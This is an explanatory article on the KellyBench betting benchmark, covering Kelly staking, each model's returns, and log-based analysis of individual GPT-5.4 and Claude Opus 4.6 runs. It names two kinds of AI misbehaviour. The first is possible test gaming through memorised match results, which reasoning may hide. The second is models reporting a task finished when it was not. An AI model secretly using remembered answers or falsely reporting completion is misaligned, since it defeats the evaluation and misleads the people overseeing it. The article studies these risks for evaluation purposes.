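# KellyBench results by model, and how much they varied from run to run

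## How a KellyBench run works

KellyBench is a test in which an AI model manages a betting bankroll through a replay of the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football. A run is one complete attempt at the season, and the matches, results and odds are the same in every run. General Reasoning, an AI research company in London, released KellyBench in early April 2026 with three runs for each of eight models. At the end of that month it published a revised version with five runs for each of five models. Every model lost money on average, but results varied widely between runs of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, made a profit of about 34% in one run and lost everything in three others.

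So the difference has to come from what the model did, and a run gives it a lot to do.

### One matchday after another

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that moves through the season one matchday at a time. A matchday is a date with at least one match, and this season has 120 of them. The model starts with £220, which is scaled up to £100,000 in the published results. Its goal is to grow that bankroll as much as possible over the long term. It acts through tool calls, which are commands that tell the surrounding software to place a bet or run a script, for example.

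Each matchday follows the same cycle. The model retrieves the day's fixtures and the closing odds, which real bookmakers offered shortly before kick-off. It can then build a new forecasting program or run an earlier one in a sandbox, an isolated computer with four processors, 16 GB of memory and the usual Python libraries for data analysis. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, over 2.5 goals (three or more) or under 2.5 goals (two or fewer), and can place several bets on one match. When the model requests the next matchday, the software settles the bets against the real results, updates the bankroll and provides the scores and player statistics from the matches just played. The model can use this new data to retrain its program.

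The simulation does not advance until the model has placed at least one bet. Grady and colleagues added this rule so that models would put effort into forecasting instead of going the whole season without betting. A one-penny bet is enough, so a model that finds nothing worth backing can still protect its money.

The model gets Premier League results back to 1993–94, with shots, corners, cards and referees from 2000–01 and bookmakers' odds from 2002–03. A second dataset covers individual players in the major European leagues and cups from 2008 onwards. It includes line-ups, minutes, goals, tackles and, where available, expected goals (an estimate of how many goals a set of chances would normally produce). The model does not get tracking data on players' movements or the line-ups for the match it is about to bet on, though the closing odds may already reflect those line-ups.

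A full run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, enough to strain a model's memory of its earlier steps, so the surrounding software summarizes old material as the run goes on. Grady and colleagues estimate that one run costs about $2,000 for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so five runs would cost roughly $10,000. They cite this expense as a reason for testing on a single season. KellyBench also includes three older seasons (2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21) for training models.

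### Odds, edge and the size of a bet

KellyBench uses decimal odds, which give the total payout for each £1 staked. At odds of 3.0, a winning £10 bet returns £30, for a profit of £20. Dividing 1 by the odds gives the implied probability, at which the bet breaks even, here 33.3%.

For the opening match of the season, Burnley against Manchester City, the odds were 8.0 for a Burnley win, 5.5 for a draw and 1.33 for a City win. The implied probabilities are 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%, which add up to 105.9%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin, or overround. Grady and colleagues report that the available margins ran from 2% to 7% and that they chose odds from the middle of that range, with an overround of 5.3%. At that margin, a bettor who knows no more than the bookmaker loses about 5p of every pound staked.

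To make money, a bettor therefore needs an edge: a positive expected profit per pound. If a bettor thinks an outcome has a 40% chance and the odds are 3.0, the expected payout is 0.4 × £3 = £1.20 per pound, an edge of 20%. But an edge does not settle how much to stake. Someone who bets the whole bankroll every time will sooner or later lose it, however good the bets are. In 1956 John Kelly derived the share of the bankroll that gives the fastest long-run growth:

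f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability of winning and r is the profit per pound on a winning bet (the decimal odds minus 1). The top of the fraction is the edge, so the Kelly stake, as a share of the bankroll, is the edge divided by r. In the example, that is 20% divided by 2, or 10% of the bankroll.

The formula takes p as given, so an error in p can turn a large expected gain into a heavy loss. Suppose the 40% was a mistake and the true probability is 31.7%, which is what odds of 3.0 imply after a 5.3% overround is removed proportionally. Each win multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. After 100 such bets, the typical bettor has about 24% of the starting money left. If the 40% had been right, the same stakes would typically have left the bettor with about 2.6 times the starting money.

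Bettors usually protect themselves with fractional Kelly, which means betting a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends. A bettor who stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount and makes the same mistake typically keeps about 83% of the money after 100 bets. When the forecast is good, though, the money grows more slowly, with a typical gain of about 54% compared with about 164% for full Kelly.

Grady and colleagues also give the general relation for odds with no margin:

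growth = D(truth, odds) − D(truth, forecast)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion makes money only when the forecast is closer to the truth than the odds are. If the odds include a margin, the forecast has to be better than the bookmaker's by enough to cover it.

The paper reproduces the opening matchday from a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that finished the season with close to its starting bankroll. The model had trained its program on ten seasons of data and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, with some rounding.

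| Bet | Odds | Implied probability | Program's probability | Edge | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.0 | 12.5% | 40.1% | 221% | £17 |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 48% | £6 |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 75.2% | 33.0% | −56% | none |
| Over 2.5 goals | 1.67 | 59.9% | 50.5% | −16% | none |
| Under 2.5 goals | 2.2 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 9% | £5 |

Burnley had just come up from the second division and City were the reigning champions, so an edge of 221% almost certainly came from a fault in the program. City won 3–0. All three bets lost, and the bankroll fell from £220 to £192 on the first day. The staking rule worked as designed and limited the loss, since full Kelly would have staked about £69 on Burnley alone.

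### The score, and what changes between runs

After each matchday the software calculates a reward, the logarithm of the new bankroll divided by the old one. For that opening day it is log(192/220), or about −0.14. The daily rewards add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the starting one, so the total depends only on those two amounts. Doubling the bankroll adds 0.69 to the total, and halving it subtracts the same amount. The benchmark is named after Kelly staking, the strategy that maximises the expected value of this total.

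On this scale, no gain can offset ruin, because the logarithm of the bankroll approaches minus infinity as the bankroll approaches zero. The headline results instead use percentage returns, which count a ruined run as −100%. That penalty is much milder, and because it is finite, ruined runs can be averaged with profitable ones.

Every run of the test season has the same fixtures, results, odds, data and starting money, so runs differ only in the model's choices. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge, and a small difference in August can determine which forecasting program the model relies on until May. In its profitable run, Gemini retrained its program every day and kept its stakes small. In one of its ruined runs, it put 38% of the bankroll on thirteen simultaneous bets on the second matchday and never recovered. In another,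 it loosened its rule for accepting bets until it accepted some with an expected loss of up to 10%.

### Whether the models remembered the season

KellyBench replays the 2023–24 season. Every tested model's training data extends past the end of that season, so it probably includes the results. Grady and colleagues worry that models could recall individual scores or roughly how the season went, or look up results online.

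The last of these is the easiest to prevent, because the sandbox has no network access. A model that tries to get online three times is disqualified and loses its bankroll. The only safeguard against relying on memory is an instruction to follow a rule-based strategy and not bet on intuition. The penalty for breaking that rule is a ban and the loss of the bankroll.

When GPT-5.4 looked at the opening fixture, it wrote, "I know the actual result of Burnley vs Man City was 0-3 away". It noted that this pointed to bets on City and on over 2.5 goals, but then said it had to rely on a model and followed its forecasting program.

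Grady and colleagues think memory did not drive the bets, mainly because the models did so badly. This is a good argument against wholesale cheating, since staking the whole bankroll on ten certain wins in a row would multiply it by 17 even at odds as short as 1.33. They also looked for strategies that shifted conveniently from match to match and found that the models rarely changed their strategies at all. The strategies were crude by the standards of professional bettors, which makes an elaborate hidden scheme less likely. All three Claude Opus 4.6 bets on the opening match went against the real result, which is consistent with this view.

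Subtler leaks are harder to rule out. The season was unusually high-scoring, with 3.28 goals a match against a historical average of 2.67, and it had 82 draws instead of the usual 97. Football forecasters often adjust their programs to predict more draws. Grady and colleagues point out that a model that remembered the season could leave out this adjustment without anything in its code looking wrong.

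*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. It tested nine models on forecasting questions, some resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. Without any instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed just 48% of that gap, even though their written reasoning rarely referred to later events. Models trained to reason at length made even fewer such references but had larger remaining gaps. This weakens the case from KellyBench's logs, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether memory influenced it.

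Finance has a similar problem. *Profit Mirage* (2025) compared five AI trading systems in two periods, one before and one after the underlying model's training data ended. The market rose by 13–14% in both, but all five systems did significantly worse in the later period. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that their Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62%. It also covers work that found a modest effect, and one case where hiding company names improved returns, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies was more distracting than helpful. The effect of memory seems to depend a lot on the task.

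Models' memory probably affects results less in KellyBench than in the setup that Li and colleagues tested, where models stated probabilities directly. In KellyBench, the probabilities are supposed to come from code fitted to earlier seasons, so memory can affect results only through the design of the program or the choice of bets. A large effect on the average returns is therefore unlikely, and any leak would presumably have inflated them. It is less clear whether a leak affected the few profitable runs, because a small one could help a single run without lifting the average above zero.

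Grady and colleagues plan to move to live matches once models start to perform well or show signs of cheating. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) used a language model to predict exact football scores after the season had ended. It could not rule out memorised results either, but it calls a live test, with the method fixed in advance, "mandatory".

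## Each model's return in the first three runs and after two more

Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average loss in the results General Reasoning released in early April 2026. General Reasoning then ran five of the models two more times each and dropped the other three from its main results. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 4.6 was second to GPT-5.4, though its own average had barely changed. For both models, the new runs were far more extreme than the first three.

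### Three runs each for eight models

The April release covered eight models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20, Arcee's Trinity, Z.ai's GLM-5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

Opus lost about 11%, and one of the three attempts came close to breaking even, according to El Cronista's *Los modelos de IA pierden hasta la camisa apostando*, a Spanish-language news article. AI Directory, a website that summarised the Financial Times's coverage, gives the same figure for Opus and an average loss of 13.6% for GPT-5.4. Neither article gives an average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both describe one run with a profit of about 34% and another that lost everything.

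Accounts of Grok 4.20's losses conflict. According to AI Directory, it lost everything, while according to Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*, it lost nearly 90% of its bankroll. El Cronista reports, and Grady and colleagues confirm, that Grok went bankrupt once and failed to finish its other two runs, which probably explains the difference. In both unfinished runs, Grok got stuck in a loop and declared the task complete while the season was still going.

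None of the three articles explains how General Reasoning counted an unfinished run. If it counted each one as a total loss, Grok's average is −100%. If it counted the money left, the average would be −90% if the two unfinished runs had lost an average of 85%. Both figures could therefore be right under different counting methods, but neither is much use as a measure of how well Grok bets.

The counting rule matters even more for Trinity. It placed no bets in two of its three runs because it failed to find the betting tools or to call them correctly. Without a bet, those runs never got past the first matchday and kept their starting money, which at face value is a return of 0%. Trinity's average could then be no worse than −33%, even if its third run lost everything. That would beat three of the five models in the later results and put Trinity third, which is too high for a model that failed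 to place a bet in two of its three runs.

| Model | Average return, three runs | Known about the individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | one close to break-even |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.6% | none made money (inferred below) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | probably −43% (inferred below) | one gained 33.7%, at least one ended in ruin |
| Grok 4.20 | −100% or nearly −90% | one ended in ruin, two unfinished |
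| Arcee Trinity | a loss | two placed no bets |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | a loss | |
| GLM-5 | a loss | |
| Kimi K2.5 | a loss | |

Grady and colleagues left Grok, Trinity and Flash Lite out of the revised results because the three could not complete the season reliably. They give evidence of this for Grok and Trinity but describe no particular failure by Flash Lite, so the case for dropping it is weaker.

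### Five runs each for five models

The revised paper, dated April 30, has 25 runs. General Reasoning added runs to make it easier to tell the models apart statistically. Every model ran with its maximum reasoning budget.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 |
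| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 |

Of the 25 runs, three made money, six ended in ruin and the other 16 lost part of the bankroll. The average return over all 25 was a loss of about 45%.

GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets, although a complete run needs at least 120 because one bet is required per matchday. The count most likely leaves out token bets. One GPT-5.4 run staked a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays, and a human-built strategy in the same paper has a count of 39 for the whole season. If token bets are left out, the column shows how often a model chose to bet more than a token amount, which is probably more useful than the total number of bets.

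### The individual runs

The paper's main table has only the best and worst run for each model. Its appendix describes many of the others, and most of the remaining returns can be calculated by subtraction.

The appendix gives four of Opus's five returns: +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8% and −44.7%. The average over all five runs is −11.2%, so the missing run lost about 18.8%. GLM-5's four known returns are −14.3%, −29.7%, −62.1% and −100%, and the same method puts its fifth at about −51.9%.

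Subtraction isn't needed for Gemini. Its five runs were a gain of 33.7%, a loss of 63.6% and three ruined runs, which average to the expected −66.0%.

For Kimi, the appendix gives one return (−77.7%), two ruined runs, and two final bankrolls, £40 and £25. From a starting bankroll of £220, those final bankrolls mean losses of about 82% and 89%. The five runs average −89.6%, which matches the main table.

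GPT-5.4's returns are the hardest to reconstruct, because the appendix gives only those of its best and worst runs. The other three runs must average −13.6%. None of them made money, since GPT-5.4 had only one profitable run, and none lost more than 32.9%.

| Model | Returns from best to worst (%) | Middle run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.1, three runs averaging −13.6, −32.9 | between −4 and −20 |
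| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21.5, −0.3, −13.8, about −18.8, −44.7 | −13.8 |
| GLM-5 | −14.3, −29.7, about −51.9, −62.1, −100 | about −51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7, −63.6, −100, −100, −100 | −100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −77.7, about −82, about −89, −100, −100 | about −89 |

Gemini beats Kimi on average only because of its one good run. Its other four runs averaged −91%, slightly worse than Kimi's overall average, and its median run lost everything. Going by these runs, a single season with Gemini would have a one-in-five chance of a large profit and a three-in-five chance of ruin. Kimi's chance of ruin would be two in five, but none of its runs made a profit.

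The middle runs do not settle whether GPT-5.4 or Opus ranks higher at the top of the table. GPT-5.4's middle run could be better or worse than Opus's 13.8% loss, depending on the three unknown returns.

### Which runs were new

The tables in the revised paper do not separate old runs from new ones, so the following is inferred on the assumption that General Reasoning kept each model's first three runs unchanged. If it did, the new runs for both leading models can be identified from the three-run averages from April.

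Of the ten ways to choose three of the five Opus runs, only one gives an average that rounds to −11%. Those runs lost 0.3%, 13.8% and 18.8%, for an average of −11.0%. The next closest set averages −12.3%, and it leaves out the near break-even run that El Cronista reported in April. So the two added runs were almost certainly the 21.5% gain and the 44.7% loss. Adding them moved the average by about a quarter of a point but widened the gap between the best and worst runs from about 18 points to 66.

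GPT-5.4's 34.1% gain must have come in one of the two added runs. If it had been among the first three, the other two would have had to lose about 37% each on average to bring the average down to −13.6%, but GPT-5.4's worst run lost 32.9%. The two added runs sum to +1.2 points, so the other added run lost about 33%, which makes it the worst run. The average rose from −13.6% to −7.9% mostly because nearly the same total loss was spread over five runs instead of three. GPT-5.4's range was at most 33 points in the first three runs and is 67 points across all five.

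Opus was in first place after three runs, 2.6 points ahead of GPT-5.4. After two more runs, GPT-5.4 leads by 3.3 points. Without each model's best run, the remaining four average about −18% for GPT-5.4 and −19% for Opus.

The leader also changes if KellyBench's own logarithmic reward is averaged and converted back to a percentage. On this measure, Opus averages −11.3% over the first three runs and GPT-5.4 between −13.6% and −14.8%. (GPT-5.4 has a range because three of its returns are known only as a total.) Over five runs, Opus falls to −14.1% and GPT-5.4 improves to between −10.3% and −11.1%. Opus does worse on this measure because a 44.7% loss takes an 81% gain to undo, and its good run gained only 21.5%.

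Gemini's average got much worse. Its first three runs included the 33.7% profit and at least one ruin. If the third run was the 63.6% loss, the April average was −43%, and both added runs ended in ruin. If the third run was also a ruin, the April average was −55%. The first case is more likely, because El Cronista and AI Directory each mention only one bankruptcy. The new runs for GLM-5 and Kimi cannot be identified this way without their three-run averages.

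### Leftovers and mismatches in the revised paper

Two sentences in the appendix support this reconstruction, because they are wrong now but would have been right in early April. One calls the Opus run used for the opening-matchday example the model's "best seed (-0.2% ROI)", where "seed" means a run. This is evidently the run listed elsewhere at −0.3%, since both lost £28 on the first day, and it would have been the best Opus run until another gained 21.5%. The other sentence calls Gemini's 33.7% profit the best single result in the benchmark, which was true until GPT-5.4 made 34.1%.

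Other errors are harder to explain. The appendix describes Opus as the only model that avoided ruin in all five runs, but GPT-5.4 did too, as the main text states. The appendix also describes Opus as the most consistent performer, but Kimi had the smallest gap between its best and worst runs, at 22 points. Kimi's gap was small only because all five of its runs went badly.

One of the Kimi returns is also hard to reconcile with the text. On the published scale of £100,000, the run listed at −77.7% would have ended with about £22,300. But the main text seems to show the same run down to £15,700 when Kimi wrote its sixth "final summary" of a season that was still going, and the appendix describes it placing only token bets late in the season. It may have won some money back between those two points. The listed return is probably right, because replacing it with the loss implied by £15,700 would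 lower Kimi's average to about −91%, further from the published −89.6%.

A more important mismatch concerns how many runs kept their forecasting programs up to date. According to the text, most runs fitted a program once and never updated it, but the table of failures lists only seven such runs out of 25. The returns are more consistent with the table. Grady and colleagues report average returns of −11.1% for runs that adapted fully, −49.6% for those that adapted partly and −70.0% for those that never adapted. If the three groups cover all 25 runs, only one split reproduces the overall average: six that adapted fully, 13 partly and six not at all. Six is close to the table's seven and well short of a majority. With that split, the −11.1% and −70.0% averages are each based on only about six runs.

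### Newer models

Results from June 2026 add four newer open models, whose weights anyone can download. GLM 5.2 lost about 30% and Kimi K2.6 about 60%. Two models from the French company Mistral lost 78% and 99%.

Both new Chinese models beat their predecessors' averages, GLM by about 22 points and Kimi by about 30. The Kimi result is the more convincing sign of progress, because its 60% loss is smaller than the loss in any of the five Kimi K2.5 runs. GLM 5.2's loss is about the same as that of GLM-5's second-best run, so the older model could already do that well in a good run. Neither new model came close to the April averages of GPT-5.4 and Opus.

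Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the closed models they had in the April results. The leaderboards alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of whether AI can do a lawyer's job, list the newer Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

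## How GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won and lost money

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only models that never went broke, with average losses of 7.9% and 11.2%. Their individual runs ranged from a 34% gain to a 45% loss. The run logs, which contain the instructions, the model's written reasoning, each command it issued and the result, help explain this range.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a final score alone cannot show how an AI system reached it. A system that fixes a software bug may have understood the problem or copied the fix from the project's history. Similarly, a betting profit can come from good forecasts, a lucky longshot or a coding error, and the log often makes it possible to tell which.

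Logs are much less useful for judging how often a result would recur. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn that patterns found by reading logs are not rigorous evidence until they are tested statistically across many logs. In their example, a cybersecurity test, reading a few low-scoring attempts showed that the model sometimes refused to continue. Measuring how often was harder, because a keyword search missed refusals with unexpected wording. KellyBench has only five runs per model, and the published accounts give the most detail on the best and worst, so any habit the model showed in a winning run can look like the reason it won.

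### The GPT-5.4 run that stopped betting

One GPT-5.4 run used about 160 tool calls to work on its forecasting program before it placed a bet, about a fifth of the 848 calls GPT-5.4 averaged for a whole season. The program used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into probabilities. Its inputs included recent form and Elo ratings, which rise when a team wins and fall when it loses, and change more after surprising results. GPT-5.4 tested the program by fitting it to matches up to a certain date, forecasting the ones that followed, and moving the date forward.

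The program had a log loss of 0.974, against 0.971 for the closing odds. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave the actual result, so lower is better. Giving each of the three possible results a one-third chance would score 1.099. The program achieved about 98% of the market's improvement over that baseline, which is respectable but not enough to profit from.

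Breaking even is much harder than matching the market's forecasts because the bookmaker takes a margin. At a 5.3% overround, a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll over the three results in proportion to the forecast needs a log loss of roughly 0.919 to break even, about 0.052 below the market's. A bettor who can skip matches needs a smaller advantage over the market, but GPT-5.4's program had none.

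GPT-5.4 sensibly staked a penny at a time on 72 of the 120 matchdays (60%). With one bet on each of those days, it could lose at most 72p on them. Grady and colleagues do not give this run's return, but it made no profit, and nearly all of its loss must have come from the other 48 matchdays.

In the same run, GPT-5.4 was also cautious about newly promoted teams. Luton, for example, had no Premier League matches in the data, which start in 1993. GPT-5.4 added an input for the share of a team's last twenty matches played in the second division, which in effect left the forecast to the odds when there was little data on a team. In another run, GPT-5.4 did much the same by having its program ignore unfamiliar team names. Both methods made the program less likely to find false edges on promoted teams, though neither could find real ones.

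### Switching between four betting rules

GPT-5.4's worst run, which lost 32.9%, used what Grady and colleagues call the model's most sophisticated strategy. It kept a running total of the returns from four betting rules and used whichever was ahead. Statisticians call this a bandit method, after the problem of learning from results which of several slot machines to play.

The published account does not explain why the method failed, but betting returns are so noisy that it had little chance of picking the right rule quickly. Suppose all four rules select bets at odds of 3.0 and none has an edge, so each loses 5% on average. After 30 bets, a rule's measured return has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. If the rules select bets on different matches, the best of the four will typically show a profit of around 20% by luck. The bandit would then switch to that rule and keep losing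 5% of its stakes on average.

Switching rules less often would have helped little, because each rule would need nearly 800 bets to reduce the standard error to 5 points, and the season has only 380 matches.

### How one Aston Villa win made GPT-5.4's best run

The run that gained 34.1% used a simpler strategy. It combined logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and staked a flat 8% of the bankroll on each bet. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly staking at length in its reasoning, but in all five runs it used simpler percentage rules like this one.

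A flat 8% stake needs a much larger edge to justify it at long odds than at short ones. At odds of 2.0, it is the full Kelly stake for a bettor with an 8% edge. At odds of 10.0, the edge would have to be 72%, which means believing that an outcome has a 17.2% chance when the odds imply 10%. The rule therefore stakes too much on longshots unless the forecasts are extraordinarily good.

The bankroll peaked at £496, more than double the starting £220, but GPT-5.4 later lost ten bets in a row in March and April. Ten straight losses at 8% of the bankroll each would reduce it by 57%. GPT-5.4 then bet £8.64 on Aston Villa to win at Arsenal at odds of 10.0. If that was 8% of the bankroll, it had fallen to about £108.

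Villa won 2–0 on April 14, 2024. The goals came in the 84th and 87th minutes, according to Football Web Pages' *Arsenal 0* (2024). The bet returned £86.40, and the run finished the season with about £295.

Without those late goals the run would have lost money. It staked a percentage of its bankroll, so losing the bet would have shrunk every later stake. The win took the bankroll from about £108 to £186, and the remaining bets raised it by another 59%. A loss would have left about £99, and the same 59% growth would have brought that to £158. Even if every later stake had stayed the same, subtracting the £86.40 would have left a final bankroll of about £209, a loss of about 5%.

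| Arsenal–Villa bet | Later stakes | Final bankroll | Return | GPT-5.4's five-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| won | as placed | £295 | +34.1% | −7.9% |
| lost | the same in pounds | £209 | −5% | −15.8% |
| lost | the same share of the bankroll | £158 | −28% | −20.4% |

The last row is probably closer to what would have happened, since it follows the run's own staking rule. In both cases, GPT-5.4 would have had no profitable runs and a worse average than Opus.

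The bet was still worthwhile if Villa's true chance was above 10%, and a bettor who takes longshots expects a few wins to cover many losses. But one win is very weak evidence that GPT-5.4's program could spot underpriced longshots. With the margin removed, the odds implied a chance of about 9.5%, so a bettor with no insight would win a bet like this roughly one time in ten.

Rerunning the simulation would not help settle this, because Villa win at Arsenal in every run. It could only show whether GPT-5.4 backs them again. Testing the forecasts behind the bet would require many other longshots, preferably from other seasons.

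### Opus's opening-day bet on Burnley

Opus's near-breakeven run started with the £28 loss on Burnley against Manchester City. Opus had bet £17 of that on Burnley to win, which its program gave a 40.1% chance, while the odds implied 12.5%.

The program used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. After the loss, Opus concluded that the program was relying mostly on how often home teams win in general. The forecast fits that diagnosis, because its probabilities would be reasonable for two teams about which nothing was known. It gave City, the champions, just a 33.0% chance of winning and put the draw at 26.9%, close to the historical average of about 25.5%.

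Opus rebuilt the program around a Poisson model, which estimates how many goals each team should score and uses that to calculate the chance of each result. It also pulled the forecasts toward the bookmaker's odds. The weights are not published, but if the odds (after removing the margin) had 90% of the weight and the old forecast had 10%, Burnley's chance would be 14.6%. The program would still back Burnley, because the break-even chance is 12.5%, but a quarter-Kelly stake would be about £1.30 instead of £17.

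The bankroll fell to £135 and then recovered to £219, almost exactly where it started. Grady and colleagues call this the most impressive self-correction in the benchmark. Opus diagnosed the problem well, but the recovery is weaker evidence that the repair worked. If Opus switched programs straight after the first day, the new program lost 30%, from £192 to £135, before gaining 62%. Its overall gain of 14% is a good result, but the repair would have looked like a failure when the bankroll was at £135.

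### Why Opus followed forecasts it doubted

In several runs, Opus recognised that its program was wrong about the three promoted teams, Burnley, Luton and Sheffield United, but bet on the program's forecasts anyway. In one case, it reasoned that the apparent edge on a Burnley match was implausible given the squad, but that it should follow the program because it had chosen that approach.

KellyBench forbids betting on intuition and threatens a ban for it, which probably encouraged this. A model trying to comply could have treated "Burnley are not good enough to win this" as intuition. There was also a good reason to follow the program, since overruling it whenever a forecast felt wrong could have let remembered scores influence the bets.

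But the rules did not require Opus to keep a faulty program. It could have turned its doubt into a rule, such as refusing any bet where the program's probability is more than double the one implied by the odds. Burnley's was 3.2 times as high, so this rule would have blocked the £17 bet and cut the opening-day loss to £11. A GLM-5 run did write a rule of this kind, to skip Luton's matches, and carried on to the end of the season without a ban. (It kept losing money on Burnley and Sheffield United.)

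Opus also never fixed a second fault, a circularity that it described in its reasoning. Its programs used the bookmaker's odds as inputs to their forecasts, then compared the forecasts with those same odds to find profitable bets. Including the odds improves the forecasts because odds are very informative. But when a program mostly reproduces the odds, its forecasts differ from them partly because of its own errors, and the betting rule treated every large difference as an opportunity.

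Opus may have been better off ignoring one of its findings. In the run that lost 13.8%, it found in a backtest, a trial of a betting strategy on past matches, that backing draws with an apparent edge above 20% had made a profit of 15.4%. It then placed only ten bets on draws all season. Draws were about 15% rarer than usual in 2023–24, and if bets chosen by this rule had also won about 15% less often, they would have lost about 2%.

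### The flawed backtest behind Opus's best run

Opus's most profitable run gained 21.5% with a program whose backtest was badly wrong. The backtest showed a return of 9,858%, enough to turn £220 into about £21,900. No football strategy earns that much against closing odds, so a careful bettor would have looked for the error.

The error was a data leak. Opus had combined a random forest with logistic regression and then calibrated the result, adjusting the probabilities so that outcomes given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It calibrated the program on the full training set, so the backtest partly scored the program on matches whose results had already been used to calibrate it.

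Poor calibration can also distort live bets. *Calibrating a classifier*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, the Python library that Opus used, advises calibrating on data that the original program was not trained on. A program does better on its training data than on new data, so calibrating on the training data pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1. The published account does not settle whether this happened here, but if it did, the program would have overestimated its edges throughout the season.

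Opus limited its losses by staking a quarter of the Kelly amount and never more than 8% of the bankroll. It then ran the same program unchanged until May. Grady and colleagues credit the profit to this conservative staking, but that can only be part of the explanation. Small stakes protect a bankroll from bad forecasts, but they cannot make bets with an expected loss profitable on average. The bets still had to win more often than the odds implied, through either skill or luck.

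Luck alone could explain this run's £47 profit. Opus averaged about 200 bets per run, and many of its stakes were at a minimum of £2 to £5. A bettor with no edge who placed 200 separate £5 bets at odds of 3.0 would expect to lose about £50, with a standard deviation of about £99. Roughly one in six such bettors would finish at least £47 ahead.

Neither model's best result came from its most careful run. This is unsurprising for GPT-5.4, because a run that bets pennies on most matchdays has almost no chance of a 34% gain. When bettors have no edge, their results vary more as they stake more, so both the best and the worst of five runs will tend to be ones that kept betting. GPT-5.4's worst run was the one with four rules.

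Opus's careful run came closer, finishing £48 behind the run with the leaked backtest. It had lost £28 on the first day, before it rebuilt its program.

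## Forecast accuracy, strategy scores and comparison strategies

A season's return is a poor measure of betting skill because a few results can decide it. Two late Aston Villa goals probably turned GPT-5.4's best run from a loss into a 34% gain. Wunderlich and Memmert's *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (2020) uses theory, simulations and data from three sports to show that bettors can make money, by luck or systematically, without forecasting better than the market. A model's forecast accuracy and strategy quality depend less on a few lucky results. Grady and colleagues measured both and tried several other strategies on the same season.

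### How far the forecasts were from the odds

Manchester City won the opening match at Burnley, so the log losses for that match (lower is better) were:

- Opus's program, which gave City 33.0%: −log(0.330) = 1.11
- the odds, which gave City 71.0% after removing the margin: −log(0.710) = 0.34

The gap to the market is +0.77, and a positive gap means the program did worse than the odds. The gap does not depend on stakes, so no single match can dominate it. If the program in GPT-5.4's best run gave Villa a 20% chance at Arsenal, about double what the odds implied, Villa's win improved the average gap over 115 bets by only about 0.006.

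The table gives each model's average gap on the bets it placed. For scale, the third column shows how high a program's forecast would have to be to produce the same gap on an outcome with a true chance of one in three, if the odds correctly imply that chance.

| Model | Gap to the market | Forecast for a one-in-three chance | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | 42% | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | 42% | −11.2% |
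| GLM-5 | +0.054 | 50% | −51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | 52% | −66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | 53% | −89.6% |

The models rank in the same order on accuracy as on returns, apart from the tie at the top. Grady and colleagues conclude that weak forecasts were the main cause of the losses, which poor risk management made worse.

These gaps compound from bet to bet. At odds with no margin, a full-Kelly bettor's bankroll shrinks at a rate equal to the gap. After 100 bets, a gap of 0.016 typically leaves 20% of the money and a gap of 0.080 leaves 0.03%. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) similarly derives the ratio of two bookmakers' payouts on winning bets from the difference between their log losses. By that formula, a bookmaker that set fair odds using Kimi's forecasts would pay winners about 8% more than one using the market's probabilities. One using GPT-5.4's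 or Opus's forecasts would pay 1.6% more.

Log loss is still noisy over a single run. If a program gives a 42% chance to outcomes that really happen one time in three, its log loss is on average about 0.016 higher than if it had used the true probability. After 115 bets, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.016. Averaging five runs reduces the noise, but less than it would if the runs covered different matches.

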